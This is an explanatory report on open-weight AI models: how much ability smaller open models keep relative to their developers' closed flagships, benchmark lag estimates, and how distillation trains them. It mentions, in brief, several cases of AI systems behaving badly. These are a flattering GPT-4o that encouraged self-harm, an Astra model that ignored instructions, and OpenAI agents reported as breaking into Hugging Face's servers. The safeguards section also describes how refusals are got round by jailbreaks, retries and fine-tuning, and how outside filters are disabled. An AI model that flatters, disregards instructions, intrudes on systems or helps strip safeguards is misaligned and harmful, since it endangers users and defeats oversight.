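# How much capability smaller open-weight models keep relative to proprietary flagships, and the risks of releasing them

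## What open weights are and how they differ from a flagship service

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. By contrast, OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), Google and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) keep their most capable models, or flagships, on servers that they or approved partners control, and sell access to them. A developer with a closed flagship may also publish a smaller open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma family, OpenAI's gpt-oss or Meta's Muse Glimmer. The smaller model can do less than the flagship, but its developer loses control of it on the day it is released.

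### Weights, parameters and experts

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes which token is likely to come next, adds that token to the sequence and repeats. The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters. During training, the developer adjusts them over trillions of tokens of text to improve the model's predictions. The resulting values are the weights, though people in the field use the two words almost interchangeably. The weights contain everything the model has learned, so anyone who has them and the widely available software for running them has the model.

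In practice, the weights are a file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters and a 60.8 GiB file for the larger of its two open models, and 20.9 billion parameters and a 12.8 GiB file for the smaller. The files are this small because of quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. OpenAI stores most of the weights at 4.25 bits each, where 16 is common. The larger model fits in the memory of a single 80 GB data-centre graphics processor (GPU), and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have.

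Parameter counts can mislead because models differ in how many of their parameters they use at a time. A dense model, such as the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, uses all of them for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer (one stage of the computation) into parallel blocks called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. In gpt-oss-120b, each of the 36 layers has 128 experts. The router scores them all, and the model runs the four with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by score. As a result, only 5.1 billion parameters, about 4% of the total, are active for any one token.

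The total parameter count determines how much memory a model needs, and the active count largely determines how much computation each token requires. Muse Spark Open, a much bigger model that Meta released in October 2026, activates 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters, but its user must still store them all. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta suggests running it at home on a pair of Apple Mac Studio computers with up to 512 GB of memory each. The distinction also affects which models can be fairly compared. In *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, Raschka prefers to compare Muse Glimmer with Qwen3.6 27B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than with Qwen3.6 30B-A3B, which has the same nominal size as Muse Glimmer but activates only about 3 billion parameters per token.

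Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small, specialised set of examples. It changes the weights, and so the behaviour, and needs far less hardware than training from scratch. OpenAI spent 2.1 million GPU-hours training gpt-oss-120b. A light form of fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), by Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, puts the practical minimum for fine-tuning Muse Glimmer this way at one GPU. Retraining all the model's weights takes eight.

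### Open-weight and open-source

Newspapers and developers often call these models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with the human-readable code from which anyone can rebuild the program. A file of weights is more like the finished program without that code. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" for most published frontier models because the release leaves out the training data and the training pipeline. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes openness as a matter of degree that depends on what a developer releases and under what licence.

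OpenAI's gpt-oss falls somewhere in the middle of that range. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets people use and alter the model commercially, and OpenAI published a detailed description of the architecture and code for running it, but not the training text. Someone who downloads the model can therefore inspect all 116.8 billion numbers in it but can't find out what text it was trained on or retrain it from the start.

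### One harmful request, hosted and downloaded

Suppose someone asks a hosted flagship to write a program that will break into a hospital's network. The request goes from the user's account to the developer's servers and reaches a model that has undergone refusal training, which means the developer has trained it to decline harmful requests. The model often refuses, but the user may disguise the request well enough to get an answer, which is known as a jailbreak. Even then, a separate model called a classifier, which reads the prompt, the answer or both, can block what it recognises as prohibited.

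The developer can also look for patterns over time. One odd question means little, but if the same account sends forty variants of it, that looks like an attack, and staff can close the account. They can then retrain the classifier or replace the model so that wording that worked one week fails for every user the next. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards.

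Refusal training is the only one of these protections in the weights, so it is copied with the file. It is a model-level safeguard. The classifier, the monitoring, the ban and the ability to patch are service-level safeguards, which only the model's host can use.

If the same person downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, the developer has no account to ban and, because the prompts never leave the computer, nothing to monitor. The developer may have published a classifier with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user with access to the model can trivially disable any filter that sits outside it. If the developer later releases a corrected version, the copy already downloaded does not change.

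That leaves the refusal training, which the user can try to get around for as long as they like, though it may not take long. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, and that testers got past the refusals by retrying those tasks a few times. Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

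OpenAI called its safety document for gpt-oss a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems around the model and decide how to keep them safe. A company that builds a product on an open-weight model can add its own classifiers and monitoring, and so can a cloud provider that rents the model out. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend such layered controls in joint guidance for businesses, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. They concede, though, that safeguards run by the original provider "are no longer universally enforceable". A company's own filters protect it against misuse by its staff and customers, but they don't stop someone else from running the model in order to misuse it.

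Casper and colleagues note that jailbreaks work on both hosted and open-weight models, so hosting does not make a model safe. However, a host has further chances to notice the failure and respond, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot undo the release. The larger gpt-oss file fits on a 128 GB memory stick, and a copy works as well as the original and runs without contacting OpenAI. If the developer deletes the official download page, the model becomes harder to find, but existing copies still work.

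Casper and colleagues illustrate the asymmetry with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluation found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

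Copies also change as they spread. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what others can do with a downloaded model without the developer's cooperation or knowledge: fine-tune it for a different purpose, combine it with other models, compress it to run on cheaper machines, build it into an automated agent that can use software tools, and pass on the result. The developer can publish a fix for a flaw in the original, but Tse and colleagues stress that the fix reaches these modified copies only if the people who maintain them adopt it.

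Google has tried to deal with this by contract. The terms of the first Gemma models required users to make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version. Such a clause may influence a law-abiding company, but it would probably have little effect on anyone else.

### What open weights are good for

The programmer Willison (2024) disliked that clause, and his objection shows why the permanence of a release can also be attractive. People who build on a model test their prompts carefully against it, and those prompts can stop working when a host updates the model, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same. AISI also counts it as a benefit that providers cannot change or withdraw an open-weight model that people depend on.

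Open weights can also protect privacy. An organisation that runs the model on its own machines need not send its documents to an outside company, and the model works without an internet connection. OpenAI's early partners for gpt-oss, including the telecoms company Orange, explored hosting the models on their own premises for data security. They also explored fine-tuning the models on specialised datasets, which is the usual way to customise them. Tse and colleagues think customisation is particularly valuable for languages with little training data and for professional tasks that a developer of closed models might not consider worth supporting.

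Open models also tend to be cheap to use. When AISI compared prices for one of its long simulated cyberattacks, a run cost about $85 on Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 on Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices for hosted use, and neither open model is small. People who run a model themselves pay for hardware and expertise instead, which is a serious expense for the largest models. A model that fits on a laptop removes that barrier for both well-meaning and malicious users.

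Open weights also let outsiders do research that a hosted service doesn't allow. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, requires access to the model's parameters, and a hosted service normally returns only text. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 model with making independent safety research possible on a system close to the frontier. Outsiders can also use open weights to check a developer's claims and to test attacks with the same tools an attacker would have.

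People disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, the safeguards on Claude models misclassified the company's attempts to reverse-engineer the attack as an attack and blocked them, so Hugging Face used open-weight models to help with the investigation instead. That July, more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued in a letter that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that he saw no reason to expect open weights to make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. The Hugging Face case supports the letter on one narrow point, because a filter that cannot distinguish investigators from intruders will sometimes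 block investigators, but it does not show how often open weights help intruders.

### How the two-tier line-up arose

Google, whose Gemini models are closed, released Gemma on 21 February 2024 in sizes of 2 and 7 billion parameters. Google's *Gemma* announcement said the new models were built from the same research and technology as Gemini. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) called them OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 and presented them as a complement to its hosted models.

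Meta, by contrast, started with open weights. It had published the weights of its Llama models since February 2023, as Nolan (2026) recalls in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, and did not introduce a closed flagship, Muse Spark, until 8 April 2026. It released the smaller, open Muse Glimmer on 10 August and an open version of Muse Spark on 15 October. Its stronger Muse Wonder models remained available only through the company's own services, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026).

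A developer that releases the weights of a smaller model but keeps its flagship proprietary has to decide how much of the flagship's ability the smaller model needs to be worth using. It also has to assess the dangers of that ability before release, because it cannot take the model back afterwards.

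## How far smaller open models trail their developers' flagships

At release, smaller open models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and the French company Mistral matched the best closed models from about eight to sixteen months earlier. The gap to the developer's own flagship varies more, partly because some flagships are themselves far behind the frontier (the most capable models available at the time). These estimates are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. They also depend on how the gap is measured, since one that looks trivial as a percentage can amount to most of a year.

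### Points, percentages and months

Two indices combine many benchmarks into one score per model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of a set of tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a model's general ability from its available benchmark results.

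The simplest comparison is a difference in points. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives Meta's open model 35 points, 22 fewer than the 57 it gives Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's closed flagship at the time. In the 1 September 2026 edition of the ECI, Epoch AI gives gpt-oss-120b 140.7 points, 9.3 fewer than the 150.0 it gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after gpt-oss-120b.

Dividing a smaller model's score by its flagship's doesn't show how much ability it keeps, and the resulting percentages can't be compared across scales with different zeros. Muse Glimmer has 61% of its flagship's score and gpt-oss-120b has 94%, but the second figure comes from the ECI, where zero has no particular meaning. The ECI is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. LLaMA-13B, which Meta released in February 2023, before GPT-4 came out, scores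 99.9. That is 67% of GPT-5's score, which is higher than Muse Glimmer's 61% of Muse Spark's. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every ECI score, the differences between models would stay the same, but gpt-oss-120b's percentage would drop from 94% to 81%.

The Artificial Analysis index has a more natural zero, since a model that fails everything scores close to it, but its points are not shares of ability. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, v5.0.1, includes a test of long office projects in which judges compare pairs of submissions. The results produce an Elo rating, a measure from chess of how often one player beats another. The index converts this rating to a percentage, with 500 as 0% and 2,500 as 100%. A model rated 1,500 therefore gets 50%, twice the 25% given to a model rated 1,000, but only because Artificial Analysis chose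 500 as the floor.

Strict grading distorts percentages further by turning modest differences in reliability into large differences in score. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, each task has about 13 criteria, and a model gets credit for an attempt only if it satisfies all of them. If failures are independent, a model that satisfies each criterion 95% of the time passes about 52% of attempts, while one that satisfies each 90% of the time passes about 26%.

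Measuring the gap as a time lag avoids some of these problems. The lag is the time between the release of the first closed model to reach a given score and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. It is also more useful for assessing risk, because it estimates how long an ability is available only through a developer's servers before anyone can download a model that has it. Calculating the lag requires a long record of closed models' scores on the same index, which the ECI has.

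### The lag of gpt-oss-120b

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that pace, the 9.3-point gap between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 equals about eight months of progress.

Comparing release dates gives nearly the same answer. OpenAI's o1, the first closed model to score above 140.7, scored 142.7 and came out on 17 December 2024. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b 7.6 months later, on 5 August 2025. The two methods agree only because GPT-5 happened to fall almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line.

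Counting lag from release dates has its own weakness, because the frontier moves in jumps. gpt-oss-20b scores 136.8, almost four points below gpt-oss-120b, yet both have a lag of 7.6 months. OpenAI's o1-mini, released three months before o1, fell less than 0.2 points short of gpt-oss-20b's score. If o1-mini had scored slightly higher, the lag for gpt-oss-20b would be nearly 11 months, close to the trend line's figure.

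The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for gpt-oss-120b runs from 135.9 to 143.5. At the bottom of that range, the first closed model to do better was o1-mini in September 2024, a lag of almost 11 months. At the top, it was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025, a lag of about four months. Both lags are calculated as if the closed models' scores were exact, although o1's interval runs from 140.9 to 143.7. An earlier edition of the scores, which Epoch AI used in May 2026, put gpt-oss-120b at 140.8 with an upper limit of 148.0, two points below GPT-5's score. It seems safe to say that gpt-oss-120b was several months behind, but the exact number is uncertain.

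When OpenAI released GPT-5, it also offered two cheaper hosted versions, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which score 145.9 and 141.1. The larger open model was therefore about as capable as GPT-5 nano, the weakest version of GPT-5 that OpenAI sold.

### Pairs from the same developer

The table extends the calculation to other developers. The ECI scores come from the September 2026 edition, and the brackets give 90% intervals for the open models. The lag is measured from the first closed model, from any developer, that scored higher than the open one. Muse Glimmer has no score in that edition, so Meta's row uses the Artificial Analysis index, and its 22-point gap cannot be compared with those in the rows above.

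| Developer and index | Smaller open model | Closed flagship | Gap | First closed model to score higher | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ECI | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025: 140.7 (135.9–143.5) | GPT-5, August 2025: 150.0 | 9.3 | o1, December 2024 | 7.6 months |
| Google, ECI | Gemma 4 31B, April 2026: 142.4 (139.1–144.2) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026: 154.6 | 12.2 | o1, December 2024 | 15.5 months |
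| Alibaba, ECI | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, April 2026: 145.0 (142.1–148.1) | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, April 2026: 149.3 | 4.3 | o3, April 2025 | 12 months |
| Mistral, ECI | Magistral Small 1.0, June 2025: 134.2 (130.4–135.5) | Mistral Medium 3, May 2025: 135.3 | 1.2 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 9 months |
| Meta, Artificial Analysis v4.1.1 | Muse Glimmer, August 2026: 35 | Muse Spark 1.2, August 2026: 57 | 22 | No ECI score | No ECI score |

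A small gap can mean that the open model is strong or that the flagship is weak. Epoch AI lists Mistral Medium 3 as available only through a paid service and Magistral Small as free to download. Their scores are barely a point apart, which is well within the uncertainty. The gap is small because Mistral Medium 3 was weak for its time, almost 12 points behind OpenAI's o3, which had come out three weeks earlier. Alibaba's gap has a similar explanation, since its Qwen 3.6 Max Preview scored 149.3 in the same week that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7.

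Google has a much stronger flagship, and its open model trails it by more. The first closed Google model to beat Gemma 4 31B's score was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out a year and two days before Gemma 4. Gemma 4's lag behind the whole frontier is longer, at 15.5 months, but that estimate depends on o1 having beaten it by only 0.3 points, so any lag of 12 months or more is plausible.

Google's gap has also grown in ECI points, but it has hardly changed in time. In June 2024, Gemma 2 27B was 4.8 points below Gemini 1.5 Pro. The frontier was advancing by about 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived, so that gap equaled about nine and a half months of progress. The 2026 pair is 12.2 points apart, which equals ten and a half months at the current rate of 14 points a year.

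The gap also depends on the date of comparison. When Google released Gemma 3 27B in March 2025, it was 4.8 points behind Gemini 2.0 Pro. Nineteen days later, Gemini 2.5 Pro came out and the gap grew to 13.8 points. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B was initially 4.3 points behind Alibaba's best closed model, but 8.5 points behind five weeks later, when Qwen3.7-Max came out.

OpenAI's closed models have continued to improve, but it does not appear to have released a general-purpose open-weight successor to gpt-oss by December 2026, so the gap between its open and closed models keeps growing. By April 2026, gpt-oss-120b was 21 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, more than twice its distance from GPT-5 at release. OpenAI has since announced GPT-6.2 Astra (Mynavi News, *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上*, 2026).

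Alibaba updates its small models more often. On 4 December 2026 it released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which activates 3 billion parameters per token and, once compressed, runs on a single graphics card. According to IT之家's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型*, Alibaba says the model matches Qwen3.8-Flash, which has on the order of 100 billion parameters, in some abilities and beats the older Qwen3.8-27B on most tests. Alibaba's own claims suggest that its small models are improving quickly, but they don't show how far those models trail its Max flagship, because they compare the new model with other small and mid-sized models instead.

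Muse Glimmer's lag can only be estimated roughly. It scores 35 on the Artificial Analysis index, between Gemma 4 31B at 30 and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 36. If the ECI ranks the three in the same order, Muse Glimmer would score between 142.4 and 148.2 on it. Closed models first passed those levels in December 2024 and August 2025, so the lag would be between 12 and 20 months. This estimate is for Meta's small open model, not its best downloadable one, because Meta has since released the far larger Muse Spark Open.

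### Larger open models and consumer hardware

The best open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier than the small ones in the table. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

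At 14 points a year, an 8-point gain should take nearly seven months, so a lag of four months looks too short. The lag is short because Epoch AI uses a generous test of whether an open model has caught up. For each day in the period, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it re-estimates the whole index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results (bootstrapping), and treats the open model as having plausibly caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these re-estimates. A model that is probably worse can therefore pass. When Epoch AI required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

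Six months is therefore the figure to compare with the table, which also uses central estimates. The comparison is still inexact because Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, including days when the best open model was already several months old, while the table measures each model on its release day, when it is least behind. Measured on its release day, a large open model can trail by less than six months. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 157.3 when it came out in July 2026, about four and a half months after GPT-5.4 Pro passed that level in March. The small models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba trailed by roughly 3 to 11 months more than Kimi K3 did.

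The largest open models do worse on some specialised tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists newer results, including lags of about seven months on reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly and six to seven months on hacking tasks. The best score on the furniture test rose from 28% to 80% over ten months, so seven months can separate a model that mostly fails from one that mostly succeeds.

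Few people own a machine that can run a trillion-parameter model, so for most people the relevant lag is for models that fit on a consumer graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that such models match the frontier "within a year or less". A model with about 30 billion parameters can fit on such a card. At 4 bits per weight, Muse Glimmer takes up about 18 GB, and Artificial Analysis says it then runs on an RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, or on a better-equipped MacBook.

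The evidence from 2026 is mixed. On the ECI, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B lagged by 12 months, which just meets Epoch AI's estimate, and Gemma 4 31B lagged by 15.5 months, which exceeds it. Gemma does better on the Artificial Analysis index. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) put Gemma 4 31B level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. But this was GPT-5 at its "low" setting, which limits how long the model reasons and can shorten the measured lag by months. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at the "medium" setting.

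A newer model from Alibaba may trail by less. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Willison (2026) points out that this 27-billion-parameter model equals OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Luna. It is also one point behind two open models, GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion). Those three models score between 152.0 and 156.2 on the ECI, a range that the closed frontier passed between November 2025 and February 2026. If Qwen 3.8 27B would match them on the ECI, a model that runs on a consumer graphics card was six to nine months behind the frontier in August 2026. A lag of about a year therefore still seems a reasonable rule of thumb, although Google's model took longer and Alibaba's latest may have taken much less.

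Qwen 3.8 27B is slightly smaller than Muse Glimmer but scored 52, only five points behind Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Glimmer had scored 35 a week earlier, presumably on the same version of the index. A model of this size can evidently come much closer to Meta's flagship than Muse Glimmer does, and rivals like Qwen set the minimum that a new open model has to offer.

### Where Muse Glimmer falls short

A model can be better at some tasks than at others, and an overall score doesn't show this. Artificial Analysis breaks down Muse Glimmer's result and compares it with those of Qwen3.6 27B, which is about the same size and scores 38 overall, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that Google offers as a hosted service.

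| Ability (test) | Muse Glimmer | Qwen3.6 27B | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (Tau3-Banking) | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Working in a command line (Terminal-Bench v2.1) | 52% | 61% | – |
| Office tasks (GDPval-AA v2, Elo) | 953 | 1,141 | 1,141 |
| Hallucination rate, lower is better (AA-Omniscience) | 82% | 49% | 34% |

Muse Glimmer is strongest at using tools. On Tau3-Banking, where a model handles customer requests at a simulated bank by calling the bank's software, it is among the best models of its size but completes only 24% of tasks. On programming and system tasks at a command line, it scores nine percentage points below Qwen3.6 27B.

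Long office tasks are a bigger problem. In GDPval-AA, models complete realistic professional assignments, producing files such as documents and spreadsheets. Judges compare the results in pairs, and human work sets the baseline at 1,000 Elo. Muse Glimmer scores 953. By the usual Elo formula, a judge would prefer its work to the human baseline about 43% of the time, and to Qwen3.6 27B's only about 25% of the time. Kimi K2.5, which is almost level with Muse Glimmer on the overall index, scores 1,004. One possible explanation is that errors accumulate over a long task, so a slightly less reliable model loses far more often, just as missing a few criteria is enough to fail an attempt at GDP.pdf.

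AA-Omniscience is a test of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model does not get right, so a model that guesses instead of declining has a high rate. The overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Muse Glimmer has a hallucination rate of 82% and an overall score of −33, which imply that out of 100 questions it gets about 27 right and 60 wrong and declines 13. Artificial Analysis reports that Muse Glimmer's accuracy is similar to that of its peers. If Qwen3.6 27B also gets 27 right, its 49% hallucination rate means that it gets about 36 wrong and declines 37.

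The two models therefore seem to have about the same factual knowledge, but Muse Glimmer is far worse at detecting gaps in its own. They are nearly the same size, so the cause is probably how Meta trained Muse Glimmer. Size can't explain the difference, even though shrinking a model tends to reduce its factual knowledge before its reasoning ability. This matters to users because a search tool can supply a missing fact only if the model detects that it needs one.

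Size alone explains little of the pattern in the table. Gemma 4 31B has almost the same number of parameters as Muse Glimmer but does worse on office tasks, command-line work and hallucination. Part of the 22-point gap between Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark 1.2 may also come from test settings, because Artificial Analysis ran the flagship at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and Muse Glimmer at "high".

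### Errors in the indices

Artificial Analysis changes its index often, so a model's score can fall without any change in the model. Kimi K2.5 fell from 47 points in February 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B*, 2026) to 36 by August, and Gemma 4 31B fell from 39 in April to 30. The main reason was version 4.1 of the index, introduced in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It replaced three tests with harder ones, removed another and gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. Version 4.1.1 then updated the models that grade the answers, which raised scores slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

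Version 5 followed on 27 October with two new tests and three upgraded ones. On version 5.0.1, Mynavi News reports 65 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Muse Glimmer's 35 is from version 4.1.1, so it is not directly comparable with these scores.

Epoch AI's scores also change as new results come in. At its highest setting, o1 scored 140.56 in the October 2025 edition and 142.67 in the September 2026 edition. Comparing the older o1 score with the newer gpt-oss-120b score would make o1 appear slightly weaker than gpt-oss-120b. The lag calculation would then start from a later model and come out months too short.

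Developers can also distort an index by tuning their models to it. Many benchmark questions are public, so a developer can train a model on similar problems and raise its score more than its general ability. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for public ones, and warns that its estimate may understate the gap. Tuning should affect comparisons across companies, such as the lag of a Qwen model behind o3, more than comparisons between two models from one company, which has the same incentive to tune both. Artificial Analysis now bases most of its index on private data, including a test with 657 unpublished tasks in simulated business software.

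The second source of error Epoch AI identifies is that developers do not always release their best models. An index can only rank models that testers can use, so it may place the closed frontier too low. OpenAI, for example, abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it frequently ignored instructions, as Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* reports. It is not obvious how to count such a model. Astra may have been more capable than any model on sale, in which case the indices understate what OpenAI could build. But customers were not missing a better product if Astra didn't do what they asked.

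Versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini judge the long office projects that make up 15% of the current Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis uses three judges to reduce the risk that one favours models from its own family, but all three come from companies whose closed flagships top the index, and the panel cannot cancel out any preference that its members share. The index also tests mainly in English, so it provides little evidence of how a small model compares with its flagship in Hindi or Swahili.

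A published score describes the model as the tester ran it. Muse Glimmer needs about 60 GB at 16 bits per weight, and a user who compresses it to 18 GB will probably lose some quality. Fine-tuning can instead make a downloaded model better at a particular task than its release score suggests.

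## How a smaller model is trained from a larger one

Meta made Muse Glimmer mainly by distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", in this case Muse Spark. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's model card for the compressed versions, confirms this but does not describe the training steps. According to Meta's launch announcement, reproduced by IT-Online, Meta first pre-trained Muse Glimmer on Muse Spark's outputs, then moved to longer texts and more records of agents at work, and finally combined supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a different form of distillation. Verdict describes the same phases, also based on Meta's account.

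### Pre-training on Muse Spark's probabilities

In ordinary pre-training, the model's target at each point in the text is the token that comes next. Meta instead used logit distillation, in which the target is the probability the teacher assigns to every token in the vocabulary. Muse Glimmer's vocabulary has 202,048 tokens, so each point in the text supplies 202,048 target numbers.

A model produces these probabilities from logits, which are raw scores, one for each token. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

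p(a) = exp(z(a)/τ) / Σ exp(z(b)/τ)

Here z(a) is the logit of token a, τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over every token b in the vocabulary. A temperature of 1 gives the model's normal probabilities, and a higher one flattens them.

Suppose the text reads "She poured herself a cup of", the next word is "tea", and the vocabulary contains only "tea", "coffee" and "gravel". The teacher assigns them probabilities of 60%, 38% and 2%, while the untrained student assigns each a third. At a temperature of 1, training changes the student's logit for each word in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability for that word.

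| Token | Teacher | Student | Push when the target is "tea" alone | Push when the target is the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.60 | 0.33 | +0.67 | +0.27 |
| coffee | 0.38 | 0.33 | −0.33 | +0.05 |
| gravel | 0.02 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.31 |

When the correct next word in a sentence about drinking from a cup is neither "coffee" nor "gravel", training on the correct word alone treats both as equally wrong. Training on the teacher's probabilities slightly raises the student's probability for "coffee" and lowers it for "gravel", so the student learns from one sentence that people drink coffee from cups and not gravel. Ordinary training can teach the same thing, but only through many other sentences in which "coffee" is the next word.

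The quantity that training reduces is the loss. For distillation it is

distillation loss = −τ² Σ p(a) log q(a)

where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's, both at temperature τ. The factor τ² makes up for the smaller pushes that a high temperature produces. Now take two students that both give "tea" 60%. One splits the rest as the teacher does, and the other gives "coffee" 2% and "gravel" 38%. The ordinary next-token loss is −log 0.60, or 0.51, for both of them. The distillation loss is 0.75 for the first student and 1.81 for the second.

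No student's distillation loss can fall below 0.75, because the teacher assigns probability to more than one possible next word. The second student's loss exceeds that minimum by 1.06. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Since the minimum does not depend on the student, reducing the distillation loss reduces the divergence by the same amount.

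A developer can also mix the two kinds of training:

total loss = (1 − λ) × next-token loss + λ × distillation loss

With λ at 0 this is ordinary training, and with λ at 1 it is pure distillation. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) uses this form, with an optional extra term that keeps training stable. The researchers found that pure distillation did about as well as the best mixture, and that a temperature of 1 worked best. Earlier research had favoured higher temperatures, which they suspect is because those researchers trained on the same data repeatedly. At a temperature of 2, the teacher in the example would give "gravel" 9% instead of 2%, which makes the ranking of unlikely words easier to learn but also exaggerates their chances. Meta's announcement does not give the λ or temperature it used for Muse Glimmer.

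This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities. Meta has them because it has Muse Spark's weights, but an outsider who pays for a hosted flagship normally receives only text. The outsider can still train a student on that text, a method called sequence-level or hard distillation. DeepSeek made the smaller versions of its R1 model this way. But a sampled answer of "tea" doesn't show that the teacher gave "coffee" a 38% probability, so the student needs more examples to learn as much. A developer that keeps its flagship closed can therefore make a small copy of it more easily than its rivals can.

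However, at two bytes per probability, storing a full set of 202,048 takes about 400 kilobytes for every token of text, or 400 petabytes for a trillion tokens. A developer can avoid storing them by running the teacher alongside the student, or can store only the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position.

### Mid-training and post-training

After pre-training, Meta switched to data with longer contexts, more agent tasks and richer reasoning traces (written records of intermediate steps). The mix also included what Meta calls organic data, presumably text that people rather than models wrote. An agent that fixes a software bug may read twenty files, run a test, get an error and try something else. Web pages seldom show such a process from beginning to end, so a model trained only on them has few examples of long tasks to imitate.

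Post-training began from a similar idea. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model prompts with good responses and trains it to reproduce those responses token by token. The examples show what to do after a correct step, but when the model works alone, it continues from its own text, including its mistakes. If it opens the wrong file during a task, it may reach a situation that no example covers and make further errors.

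On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text. The teacher reads what the student has written and assigns a probability to each token in it. *Vibe Research*, a personal research blog, sets out a basic version in which the score for each token is

score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

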